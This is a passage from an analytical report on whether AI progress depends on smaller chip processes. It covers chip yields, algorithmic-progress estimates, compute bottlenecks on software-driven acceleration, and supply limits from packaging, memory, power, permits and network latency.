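where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area. With 0.3 defects per square centimetre, a die of 665 square millimetres, the size in the 910C, works only 14% of the time. One of 400 square millimetres, as in the Ascend 950, works 30% of the time, so each wafer yields about twice as much usable silicon. With 0.1 defects, the figures would be 51% and 67%, and the smaller die would help much less. These defect rates are invented, but they show why a manufacturer with an immature process prefers small dies.

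Huawei used 40% less silicon in total for the Ascend 950 than for the 910C, and the 950 is about a third slower at 8 bits. The 910C has 0.76 times the performance of an H100. A teardown of the 910C found that TSMC had made its logic dies, which helps explain how Huawei could make them so large. Horinger's computing power is therefore evidence of what 7 nm-class chips can do in large numbers, but not of what SMIC can manufacture.

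Huawei's plans also show how much designers can gain without a better process. Huawei aims to make the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, four times as fast as the 950. Moving to N+4 would increase density by only 20%, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies and more dies per package. If the plan succeeds, the 970 will come close to the B200 about four years after Nvidia released it. Nvidia would still be ahead, because it can use larger packages as well as denser processes. Huawei hopes to increase density later by stacking layers of logic, which it calls LogicFolding, but it doesn't expect the first Ascend chip of this kind until 2030.

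**Export controls** affect all of these factors. They keep advanced lithography machines from SMIC, foreign HBM from Huawei and Nvidia's best chips from Chinese buyers. If chips stopped shrinking worldwide, the effect would be much milder, because other countries would still have TSMC's mature production lines, plentiful silicon and their existing sources of memory.

China could ease much of its shortage of computing power without any new manufacturing process by importing Nvidia's H200, a 4 nm-class chip. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that wants to keep the export controls, estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

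## How far can better algorithms replace better chips?

A year in which algorithms improve threefold is worth about four years of better chips, if price-performance doubles every 2.5 years:

log₂ 3 × 2.5 years ≈ 4 years

Chips improving at their recent rate of 49% a year would take 2.8 years to match one year of threefold algorithmic progress. The 2.3-fold gain in energy efficiency that TSMC promises by 2029 equals about nine months of algorithmic progress at that rate. Better algorithms could therefore easily make up for an end to process shrinks, as long as the threefold rate is right and doesn't depend on ever more computing. Research since 2025 has cast doubt on both conditions.

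### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a target and record the least computing needed to train a model that reaches it each year. Hernandez and Brown (2020) used this method in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, the study of image classifiers that Cotra relied on. They warned that their result might greatly understate progress, because it ignores abilities that older methods could not have reached with any realistic amount of computing.

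*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports a scaling-law analysis of over 200 test results from models released between 2012 and 2023. An ordinary scaling law predicts a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, from its number of parameters and the amount of text it learned from. Ho and colleagues let each parameter and token count for more every year, and chose the yearly increase that best fitted the results. They estimated that the computing needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year, with an interval of 5 to 14 months (5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year). Larger training runs still contributed more than better algorithms, about seven orders of magnitude against a little over four.

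Such estimates are fragile because loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small error in measuring a model's quality produces a large error in the estimated compute saving. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, reducible loss falls as C^(−0.154), where C is compute. Cutting that loss by 10% at the same compute is therefore equivalent to roughly doubling the compute, since (1/0.9)^(1/0.154) ≈ 2.

The method also assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, reports this argument in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

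### Estimates from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year

Newer studies measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the scale behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to estimate how much less computing is needed to reach the same score. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks which model has reached each of a series of ability levels with the least computing so far. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the prices users pay to run models. The price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, or about threefold once the study removes the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment, training small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025.

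| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Equivalent years of chip progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, fixed training compute | 1.57× | 1.6 |
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 3.8 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models | 3× | 4.0 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark ability | 6× | 6.5 |
| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess for all training | 10× | 8.3 |
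| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 60× | 15 |

The last column assumes that price-performance doubles every 2.5 years. Ho's guess includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, and his 80% range is 2- to 50-fold.

The highest figures are based on very few models. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models gives a gain of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, per year. MIRI's 60-fold figure is a weighted average, and the median across its ability levels is 16-fold, according to Epoch AI.

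Catching up is also easier than being first. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, and estimates usually count only the small model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Nobody can distil a human-level AI before someone has built one, so the rate of catching up is little help in predicting when the first will arrive.

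Comparing two OpenAI models avoids some of these problems. The open model gpt-oss-20b took as much computing to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies that algorithms became 2 to 5 times as efficient each year. Threefold a year is therefore a reasonable estimate of past progress, though a developer whose computing had stopped growing might not have achieved it.

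### Gains that grow with scale

A rate of 2.8-fold a year comes to about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind this gain. They ran ablation experiments, in which they took a small modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computing the network needed to reach the same loss. The parts included the optimiser, which adjusts the parameters during training, and the method for encoding the position of each word.

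Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to Transformers, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying their separate gains. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and networks that use only some of their parameters at a time raised the total to about 76, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

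Gundlach and colleagues found a likely explanation when they trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes. The Transformer's loss fell faster as training compute grew. It needed 7.9 times less computing than the LSTM to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, but 29 times less to reach 2.5, which takes a much longer training run. They extended the two trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023:

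| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The second row refers to a mistake in a 2020 scaling law that led developers to make models too large for the amount of text they learned from. The resulting waste grows with the size of the training run. The Chinchilla experiments corrected the mistake in 2022. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run account for 88% of the total.

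The mathematics is short. Suppose the old method's reducible loss falls as C^(−α) and the new method's as C^(−β), where β is larger. If the new method uses C operations, the old one needs an amount proportional to C^(β/α) to match it. The saving is the ratio of the two:

gain ∝ C^(β/α − 1)

If two algorithms' scaling curves have the same slope, the gain from switching to the better one is the same at every scale. In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, however, the advantage over LSTMs grows 1.63-fold a year while training compute grows 4.1-fold, so the advantage is proportional to compute raised to the power of about 0.35. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the advantage by about 2.2, even without new algorithms.

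Algorithms and chips are therefore partly complements, meaning that each is more useful when there is more of the other. Forecasts usually treat them as separate factors. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, multiplies better hardware, larger investment and better algorithms to get growth in effective compute of about 10-fold a year. This method works for describing past growth, but if computing stopped growing, it would overstate future algorithmic progress, because part of the past gain came from larger training runs.

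The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method is used as the baseline. Modern Transformers that use only some of their parameters at a time improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because their lead grows with scale. The same series of models shows no yearly progress relative to ordinary Transformers, because its lead over them stays at a factor of two.

The evidence for scale dependence has weaknesses. Gundlach and colleagues' largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the factor of 352 is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers tuned them for as long as they have tuned Transformers. Ho and colleagues tested for changes in the slope of their scaling laws and found them negligible, but their method is suited to a slope that drifts a little every year and could easily miss a single jump when one type of network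 replaced another. The controlled experiment is better evidence that such a jump happened, though the size of its effect at today's scale is uncertain.

### Progress on a fixed amount of computing

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms for training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, which are tiny by current standards, improved only about 20-fold in a decade, or 1.35-fold a year. They attribute a larger gain, 32-fold over ten years, to Moore's Law. Patel and Han found somewhat faster algorithmic progress, 1.57-fold a year, with runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. If these results carry over to larger models, algorithms for a fixed amount of computing improve only about as fast as chips.

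Patel and Han also measured the effects of data and methods separately. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12, while better network designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Using both cut it by a factor of about 15, well short of the 44 expected if the two gains multiplied. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) had argued for a similar conclusion based on how developers work. They have replaced raw web pages with carefully filtered, often machine-written text aimed at the tasks they want models to do.

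Better data can partly replace better chips, because filtering text and hiring experts to write examples takes money and labour but little computing power. But the supply of text on the web is limited, and most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same web archive. They also suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. Better network designs may be worth more than 3.7, since many of them prevent large training runs from failing, a benefit that doesn't appear in small experiments.

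These experiments leave out reinforcement learning and long reasoning, which have produced much of the recent progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first reasoning models improved performance as much as a 10-fold increase in pretraining compute would have. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the year to February 2026 with little growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale alone. Algorithmic progress with compute held fixed is therefore probably faster than 1.57-fold a year, but nobody has measured it at the frontier.

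An end to shrinking would be much milder than a freeze on computing. If spending kept growing at its present pace and computing stopped getting cheaper altogether, training compute would still grow 3.5-fold a year instead of 5-fold. With an exponent of 0.35, the scale-dependent gain over LSTMs would grow 1.55-fold a year instead of 1.76-fold, so most of the growth would remain.

### Can researchers do without more chips?

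Finding new algorithms also takes chips, because developers test ideas by training models. Many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. If AI systems take over the thinking in this research, the number of experiments the available chips can run may limit progress.

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, σ is the percentage by which a laboratory increases its computing per researcher. A common formula for research effort, with equal weights for computing K and labour L, is

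effort = (½K^s + ½L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose computing (K) and research labour (L) both start at 1, and AI then multiplies labour by 100 while computing stays fixed. With σ = 2, research effort rises 30-fold. With σ = 0.5, it rises 1.98-fold, and even unlimited labour could only double it.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Measuring computing in operations gave a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and computing good substitutes. Measuring it in near-frontier experiments, meaning the number of frontier-sized training runs that a laboratory's research computing could run, gave a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour cannot replace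 experiments at all.

The answers differ because operations became much cheaper relative to salaries, while frontier-sized experiments became more expensive. Laboratories responded to cheaper operations by using far more of them per employee, as they would if computing could replace people. The price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than salaries because frontier models grew faster than computing got cheaper. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they had no good alternative.

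With only 27 observations, one for each company and year, the data cannot settle which description is right. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of possible frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments used the rest.

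How far better algorithms can replace better chips probably depends on the kind of improvement. Researchers can use small models to test a new way of filtering data, and better judgement about which experiments to run directly reduces the computing they need. But if a new network design shows its advantage only at large scale, they need a large experiment to discover it.

### Could software speed up on its own?

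In a software-only acceleration, AI improves the algorithms, the better algorithms let the same chips do more AI research, and progress keeps speeding up with no new hardware. If this happened, chips below 2 nm would matter very little. Whitfill and Wu describe the process with

speed of progress = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, F is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent φ shows whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates without limit when φ + λ is greater than 1, which past research on software suggests is possible. If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips caps F, and acceleration requires φ to exceed 1. If φ did exceed 1, a constant number of human researchers would have been enough to start the acceleration, which Whitfill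 and Wu consider implausible.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, sets two conditions. AI has to take over new research tasks fast enough, or the remaining human work becomes the bottleneck. It also has to get cheaper to run fast enough, or a fixed number of chips has to spread itself over more and more tasks. For the second condition, Tadepalli divides the growth of efficiency by the growth of research staff, both in logarithms. The result has to exceed 1:

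ln 2.5 / ln 2.36 ≈ 1.07

Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which draw the uncertain inputs at random, but Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an acceleration. The share depends mainly on how fast efficiency improves. It is 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. At Patel and Han's rate of 1.57-fold a year, the ratio would be only 0.52. This comparison is loose because their experiment measured the computing needed to train small models, while Tadepalli's condition concerns the computing needed to run large ones. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing needed for training and experiments, and including it could only make an acceleration harder to achieve.

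Several arguments suggest that chips would not be an obstacle for long. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that developers found algorithms that need large scale because they expected to have it, and might find a different kind if their computing stopped growing. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has observed that many past improvements in data look like things an automated researcher could find by trial and error. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an acceleration in AI progress but not stop it.

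On the other side, some improvements run out. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues also consider an extreme form of scale dependence:

ability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing, and ability stays at T² until the developer gets more chips. Reality is probably less strict, but any tendency in this direction would weaken the loop as it went on. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), computing came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in 5. A July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, adds that millions of virtual researchers would still have to divide up their work and put the results back together.

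### What AI already contributes to AI research

Evidence from the laboratories makes it possible to check how strong the loop is now. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is greater than 1:

return to research × research gained per point of ability × points gained from better algorithms

Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year, so the return to research is about 1. Ability rises by about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index for each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute. Each extra point therefore has to raise research productivity by about 15%.

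In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that its Claude models made them four times as productive. The benefit had been close to zero in February 2025, and Claude's score had risen by 16 points since then. Productivity therefore grew by about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). This is well short of the threshold, which would have required the models to make staff about ten times as productive.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from people judging their own work. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, lists lower estimates. One is a 1.7-fold gain in AI research labour, and a study of programmers by the evaluation group METR found a gain of only 1.04- to 1.2-fold, though METR thought the way it selected participants had biased the result downwards. A twofold gain would mean about 4% per point.

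Other measures show a rapid rise. *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how Anthropic is handing a growing share of AI development to its own models. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude made a better choice than staff 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models. Epoch AI reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software completed a very large piece of work on about 8% of working days, up from about 2% a year earlier.

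The loop was therefore too weak to sustain itself in the first half of 2026 but was getting stronger. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reaches the same judgement and expects newer systems to come close to the threshold. Forecasters were more doubtful a year earlier. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) asked how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among forecasters with strong track records, but they answered before most of the 2026 evidence existed.

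AI systems that do research also need chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A company chart described by Willison (2026) shows OpenAI's spending on AI per researcher roughly quadrupling between June and late August. If the stock of chips is fixed, using more of them to run AI researchers leaves fewer for experiments.

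A better chip process would ease that conflict only slightly. Research inputs have been growing about threefold a year. For a laboratory with a fixed power supply, chip packages 1.65 times as efficient by 2029 would provide less than six months of growth at that rate.

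## What else limits the growth of AI computing?

A developer's computing power is the number of chips it runs multiplied by the speed of each, and smaller transistors raise only the speed. Nvidia's B200 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100, which came out two years earlier, so speed per chip grew about 1.6-fold a year. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, so the number of chips sold has also been growing about 1.6-fold a year. To keep that number growing, manufacturers need more of every component, and buyers need sites, electricity and money.

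### Packaging and memory in 2025

A shortage of logic dies, HBM or advanced packaging limits the production of AI chips, however plentiful the other two are.

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers (those made on 3 to 5 nm processes).

Epoch AI began with the number of chips each company sold, which it infers from revenue, and added the parts and unsold chips that Nvidia and AMD held in stock. It multiplied these numbers by the silicon, memory and packaging that each model needs, allowing for defects. It then divided the totals by its estimates of world supply:

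| Component | Basis for the supply estimate | Supply for chips shipped in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | TSMC's revenue from each process divided by wafer prices, plus other makers' share | 3.2–3.5 million wafers |
| HBM | The memory maker Micron's estimates of the market | $31.6 billion |
| CoWoS packaging | Analysts' figures for monthly capacity | 580,000–625,000 wafers |

The supply figures don't match the calendar year, because factories make the logic about 16 weeks before a chip ships and package it about 8 weeks before. Many of the inputs, such as wafer prices and defect rates, are estimates, but errors in them are unlikely to explain the gap between 12% and 90%.

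The four designers used about 400,000 logic wafers. To get more, they could have outbid the makers of phone and laptop chips, who used most of the rest. They had almost no other buyers to outbid for HBM and packaging. Their high share of both doesn't prove a shortage by itself, because few products other than AI chips use them. But TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reports that CoWoS has been in short supply since 2023. TSMC's monthly CoWoS capacity grew about fivefold over the two years to the end of 2025 and still fell short of demand.

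When packaging is the limit, a denser process helps a little, because each package can hold more transistors. A14 would fit about 20% more into each package. TSMC increased its packaging capacity by far more than that each year by building packaging lines.

### 3 nm wafers and EUV machines in 2026

In 2026 the shortage spread to logic chips. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) describes TSMC's 3 nm wafers as one of the biggest constraints on AI computing, if not the biggest. It estimates that AI will use just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

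The move to a newer process helped cause this shortage. Nvidia, Google and Amazon shifted their main AI chips to 3 nm at about the same time, while most high-end phone and PC processors had not yet moved from 3 nm to 2 nm. TSMC was slow to prepare. The AI boom began in late 2022, but the company's annual investment didn't pass its previous peak until 2025. According to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026), TSMC could make 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month at 3 nm by the second quarter of 2026, which was still too few, and it planned to raise prices by up to 15%.

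Packaging remained scarce, although Chiam and colleagues thought in March that the CoWoS shortage was easing. In July TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He welcomed competition from Intel's packaging because it would help TSMC sell more wafers, which makes sense only if scarce packaging was limiting some wafer orders. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) found that CoWoS and both chip processes were still scarce in September.

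The immediate obstacle to making more wafers was a shortage of cleanroom space, the dust-free halls that TSMC has to build before it can install equipment. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) printing machines, all of which come from the Dutch company ASML, were not yet the bottleneck. TSMC's finance chief said on a call in July that the company did not "foresee any bottlenecks" in its expansion, because it orders tools well in advance. An analyst on the same call noted that ASML had just announced more EUV capacity for 2028. SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel expects cleanrooms to be the main limit on wafer production in 2026 and 2027, with equipment a possible bottleneck later, according to Longport.

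A smaller process eases a wafer shortage only modestly. A14 will fit about 20% more transistors on each wafer, but TSMC says developing such a process, building the factories and reaching full production takes five to seven years. New processes can also need more time on EUV machines. The first version of N3 was more expensive than N3E because it used far more EUV layers.

The indirect benefit may be larger, because phone makers that move to 2 nm leave 3 nm capacity to AI. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the 3 nm wafers intended for phones in 2026 would be enough for about 700,000 Rubin GPUs, or 12% of the 5.9 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce this year. Nvidia could use these wafers only if it also secured enough memory and packaging.

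TSMC is building on a larger scale than ever before. It has nearly 20 factories under construction and expects to double its 2 nm output in 2027, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026). Wei said in October that he couldn't tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders.

### Why more HBM means less of other memory

HBM is made in the same factories as the ordinary DRAM in phones and computers, but each bit takes about three times as much wafer area. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that HBM makes up about 9% of global demand for memory bits in 2026, which at three times the area takes up over a fifth of DRAM wafers. They expect HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses, to need close to four times as much area per bit as ordinary DRAM.

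Falling demand for consumer devices would therefore increase HBM supply less than it seems. If sales of phones, PCs and similar products fell by a quarter, they would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80% of this year's HBM demand. But making one bit of HBM means giving up about three bits of ordinary memory, so the same wafers would yield only about 27% more HBM. Memory makers also have less reason to switch to HBM now that the shortage has made ordinary DRAM about as profitable.

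Epoch AI estimates that the memory bandwidth of newly shipped AI chips has still grown at least fourfold a year. But some of that growth came from diverting existing wafers to HBM, which can't continue indefinitely. A smaller logic process doesn't increase the supply of HBM.

### Electricity

Because smaller transistors use less power per operation, they help most where a developer can get chips but not electricity.

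Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, forecast that US data centres will add 21 gigawatts of demand in 2026 and 84 gigawatts in 2030. The grid is gaining only about 15 gigawatts a year of firm capacity, which operators can rely on when demand peaks. Other customers need some of that. Solar farms and batteries add much more capacity, but little of it is firm, because solar output falls as evening demand rises and most batteries run for only a few hours. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the grid's spare capacity to run out by 2027.

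PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, is already short of generating capacity. Its auction for 2027–28 secured reserves of 14.4%, against a target of 20%. New gas plants can't fill the gap quickly because turbines and large transformers now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months.

Data centre developers are responding by generating their own power. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site generation to supply well over half of new US data centres from 2028. They argue that AI companies care more about getting electricity quickly than about its price. Epoch AI similarly calculated in 2024 that building and running gas plants for a cluster of H100s would add only about 20% to the cost of the chips.

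TSMC promises a 2.3-fold gain in logic efficiency by 2029, which would be about a 1.65-fold gain for a whole package. But a site also has to power other processors, network equipment and cooling, and Epoch AI puts the total at 1,700 watts for each 700-watt H100. If logic uses 490 of those watts and nothing else changes, the new process saves 277 watts, and the site can do only about 1.2 times as much work with the same power. The saving could be larger, because cooling needs fall along with the heat and other processors can use the new process too. The gain for a whole site is probably between 1.2-fold and 1.65-fold, equivalent to adding 200 to 650 megawatts to a one-gigawatt site.

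That would be valuable, but chips have recently been scarcer than power. In January TSMC's managers said that the large cloud companies had planned their electricity supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's wafers were now the main bottleneck, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. TSMC has an interest in describing demand as strong, but it also checks the progress of its customers' data centres to make sure its chips won't end up in storage. In October SemiAnalysis forecast 50 gigawatts of new data centre capacity in 2027 and warned that the shortage could move to chips.

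### Permits, construction and money

Local opposition has become a serious risk to construction. The Next Web's *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join the pushback* reports that New York froze permits and Texas began an open-ended audit. According to Axios' *Data centers "dug their own grave," says Texas Gov. Greg Abbott* (2026), Abbott ordered regulators to audit data centres before they could connect to the grid, and he wants the data centres to pay the full cost of the electrical infrastructure they need. By November SemiAnalysis considered most of the capacity for 2027 secure, but called a prolonged permit freeze in Texas the biggest risk to US construction for 2028.

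Forecasters disagree about how much AI capacity is already late. The Next Web reports that Goldman Sachs thinks roughly half of the AI capacity scheduled by 2028 will be late, and that JPMorgan found in the summer that builders had not broken ground on 60% of the capacity planned for 2027.

SemiAnalysis' *Stop Saying Half of US Datacenters Are Delayed* disputes a similar claim about 2026, which was based on an estimate that only 5 of 12 gigawatts were under construction. Meta's two largest campuses alone had 2.5 gigawatts under construction, according to SemiAnalysis' *Meta Compute*. Two sites are unlikely to have made up half of the national total, so the 5-gigawatt estimate was probably too low. The banks' forecasts are about later years, when permits and equipment may be harder to get. A more efficient chip process would let developers do more computing with each permitted megawatt, but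 would not speed up the permits.

Financing became less certain in the autumn. An index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in December 2026. Investors worried about the returns on AI spending and whether companies could keep financing it. Shares and bonds of the cloud company CoreWeave fell sharply in mid-October, according to 张's *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*. Companies that borrow to buy chips are more exposed to these worries than those that can pay from profits.

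TSMC kept to its plan to invest $60–64 billion in 2026. Analysts' forecasts for 2027 averaged $75 billion, but they were made before the November falls. The money for chip factories is probably the easier part to find. Dwarkesh's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that factories cost little compared with what buyers already pay for AI hardware, and that Nvidia could afford to subsidise new ones. A prolonged loss of confidence would do more damage by reducing orders for chips and data centres.

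With wafer prices rising, a smaller process would not necessarily make a limited budget go further.

### Longer waits for larger clusters

A developer can rent a few hundred chips within days, but a cluster that needs its own power plant takes years. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the lead time, the wait between planning a project and using it:

| Investment in computing | What the developer has to arrange | Lead time |
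|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4–5 years |

The delays add up because investors want to see what one cluster earns before they pay for a much larger one. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

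This estimate could be too pessimistic. Epoch AI acknowledges that the added delay might be as short as four months per tenfold increase, and that xAI built the first Colossus data centre in 122 days. SpaceX, which owns Colossus 2, is aiming for more than 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027, according to SemiAnalysis' *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*. That is about ten times the power now available to Colossus 2's computing equipment. If SpaceX succeeded, it would show that a determined company can shorten the wait for a data centre, but the company would still depend on chip factories, which take much longer to build.

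A smaller process that cut a project's hardware needs by a factor of 1.65 would remove about a fifth of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale (log₁₀ 1.65 ≈ 0.22). By Epoch AI's rule, that would save less than three months.

### Data movement and the latency wall

Even with unlimited chips, a developer could not train an arbitrarily large model, because the chips have to exchange data and some steps have to wait for others.

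During training, chips process a batch of text, combine their results and update the model's parameters before starting the next batch. Different chips can process different parts of a batch at the same time. But above a certain batch size, extra text improves each update very little, so a larger training run needs more updates in sequence.

Within each update, data has to pass through the network's layers one after another, forwards and then backwards. Large models spread each layer's arithmetic over many chips, which must share their results before the next step can begin. The shortest possible training time is therefore

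training time ≥ updates × layers × delay per layer

In Epoch AI's calculation, each layer involves four matrix multiplications in sequence, and each update passes through the layer twice, for a total of eight multiplications. On a server with eight A100s, starting and finishing even a small multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, and sharing the result takes another 9.2. At 13.7 microseconds each, the eight multiplications take about 110 microseconds per layer.

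Suppose a model has 700 trillion parameters and is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens. At 60 million tokens per batch, training takes about 230 million updates. Finishing in nine months leaves a tenth of a second for each update, which is enough for about 840 layers at 120 microseconds each. The run uses 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, and a larger one would not finish in time.

Spreading each layer over many servers lowers the limit. Epoch AI estimates that in a cluster where 2,000 chips share each calculation, the delay is about 50 microseconds per multiplication, or 400 microseconds per layer. The largest possible run is then about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

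Smaller transistors hardly change this limit. If the chip's own 4.5 microseconds shrank in proportion to A14's 15% higher speed, that would save about 0.6 of the 50 microseconds. With 1.2 times the density, slightly fewer chips could do the same work, saving another 1.3 microseconds. Together, these savings would raise the limit by about 6%. Most of the delay comes from passing messages through the network, so developers would gain more by connecting more chips directly or finding ways to train with larger batches.

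The distance between data centres adds a delay that no chip can remove. Light in an optical fibre takes about 55 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000-kilometre loop linking data centres across the United States. Each update needs two trips around the loop, so a 300-day run could have at most about 240 million updates. With batches of 60 million tokens, that again allows about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

The amount of data that sites can exchange is a tighter limit, but more spending can ease it. Sharing the updates for a model with 16 trillion parameters through a single fast network switch would take about 5 seconds each time and limit the run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI expects better switches and more fibre to raise this limit to between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP by 2030.

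Training runs are still well below these limits. Epoch AI's range for the latency wall starts at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is 600 times the compute of the largest training run at the end of 2026 if that run uses 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If training compute grew fivefold each year, it would reach that level in about four years.

### The 2030 projection and the build-out since

In 2024 Epoch AI combined the main physical limits and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4 took. Its ranges for each limit were wide:

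| Limit | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
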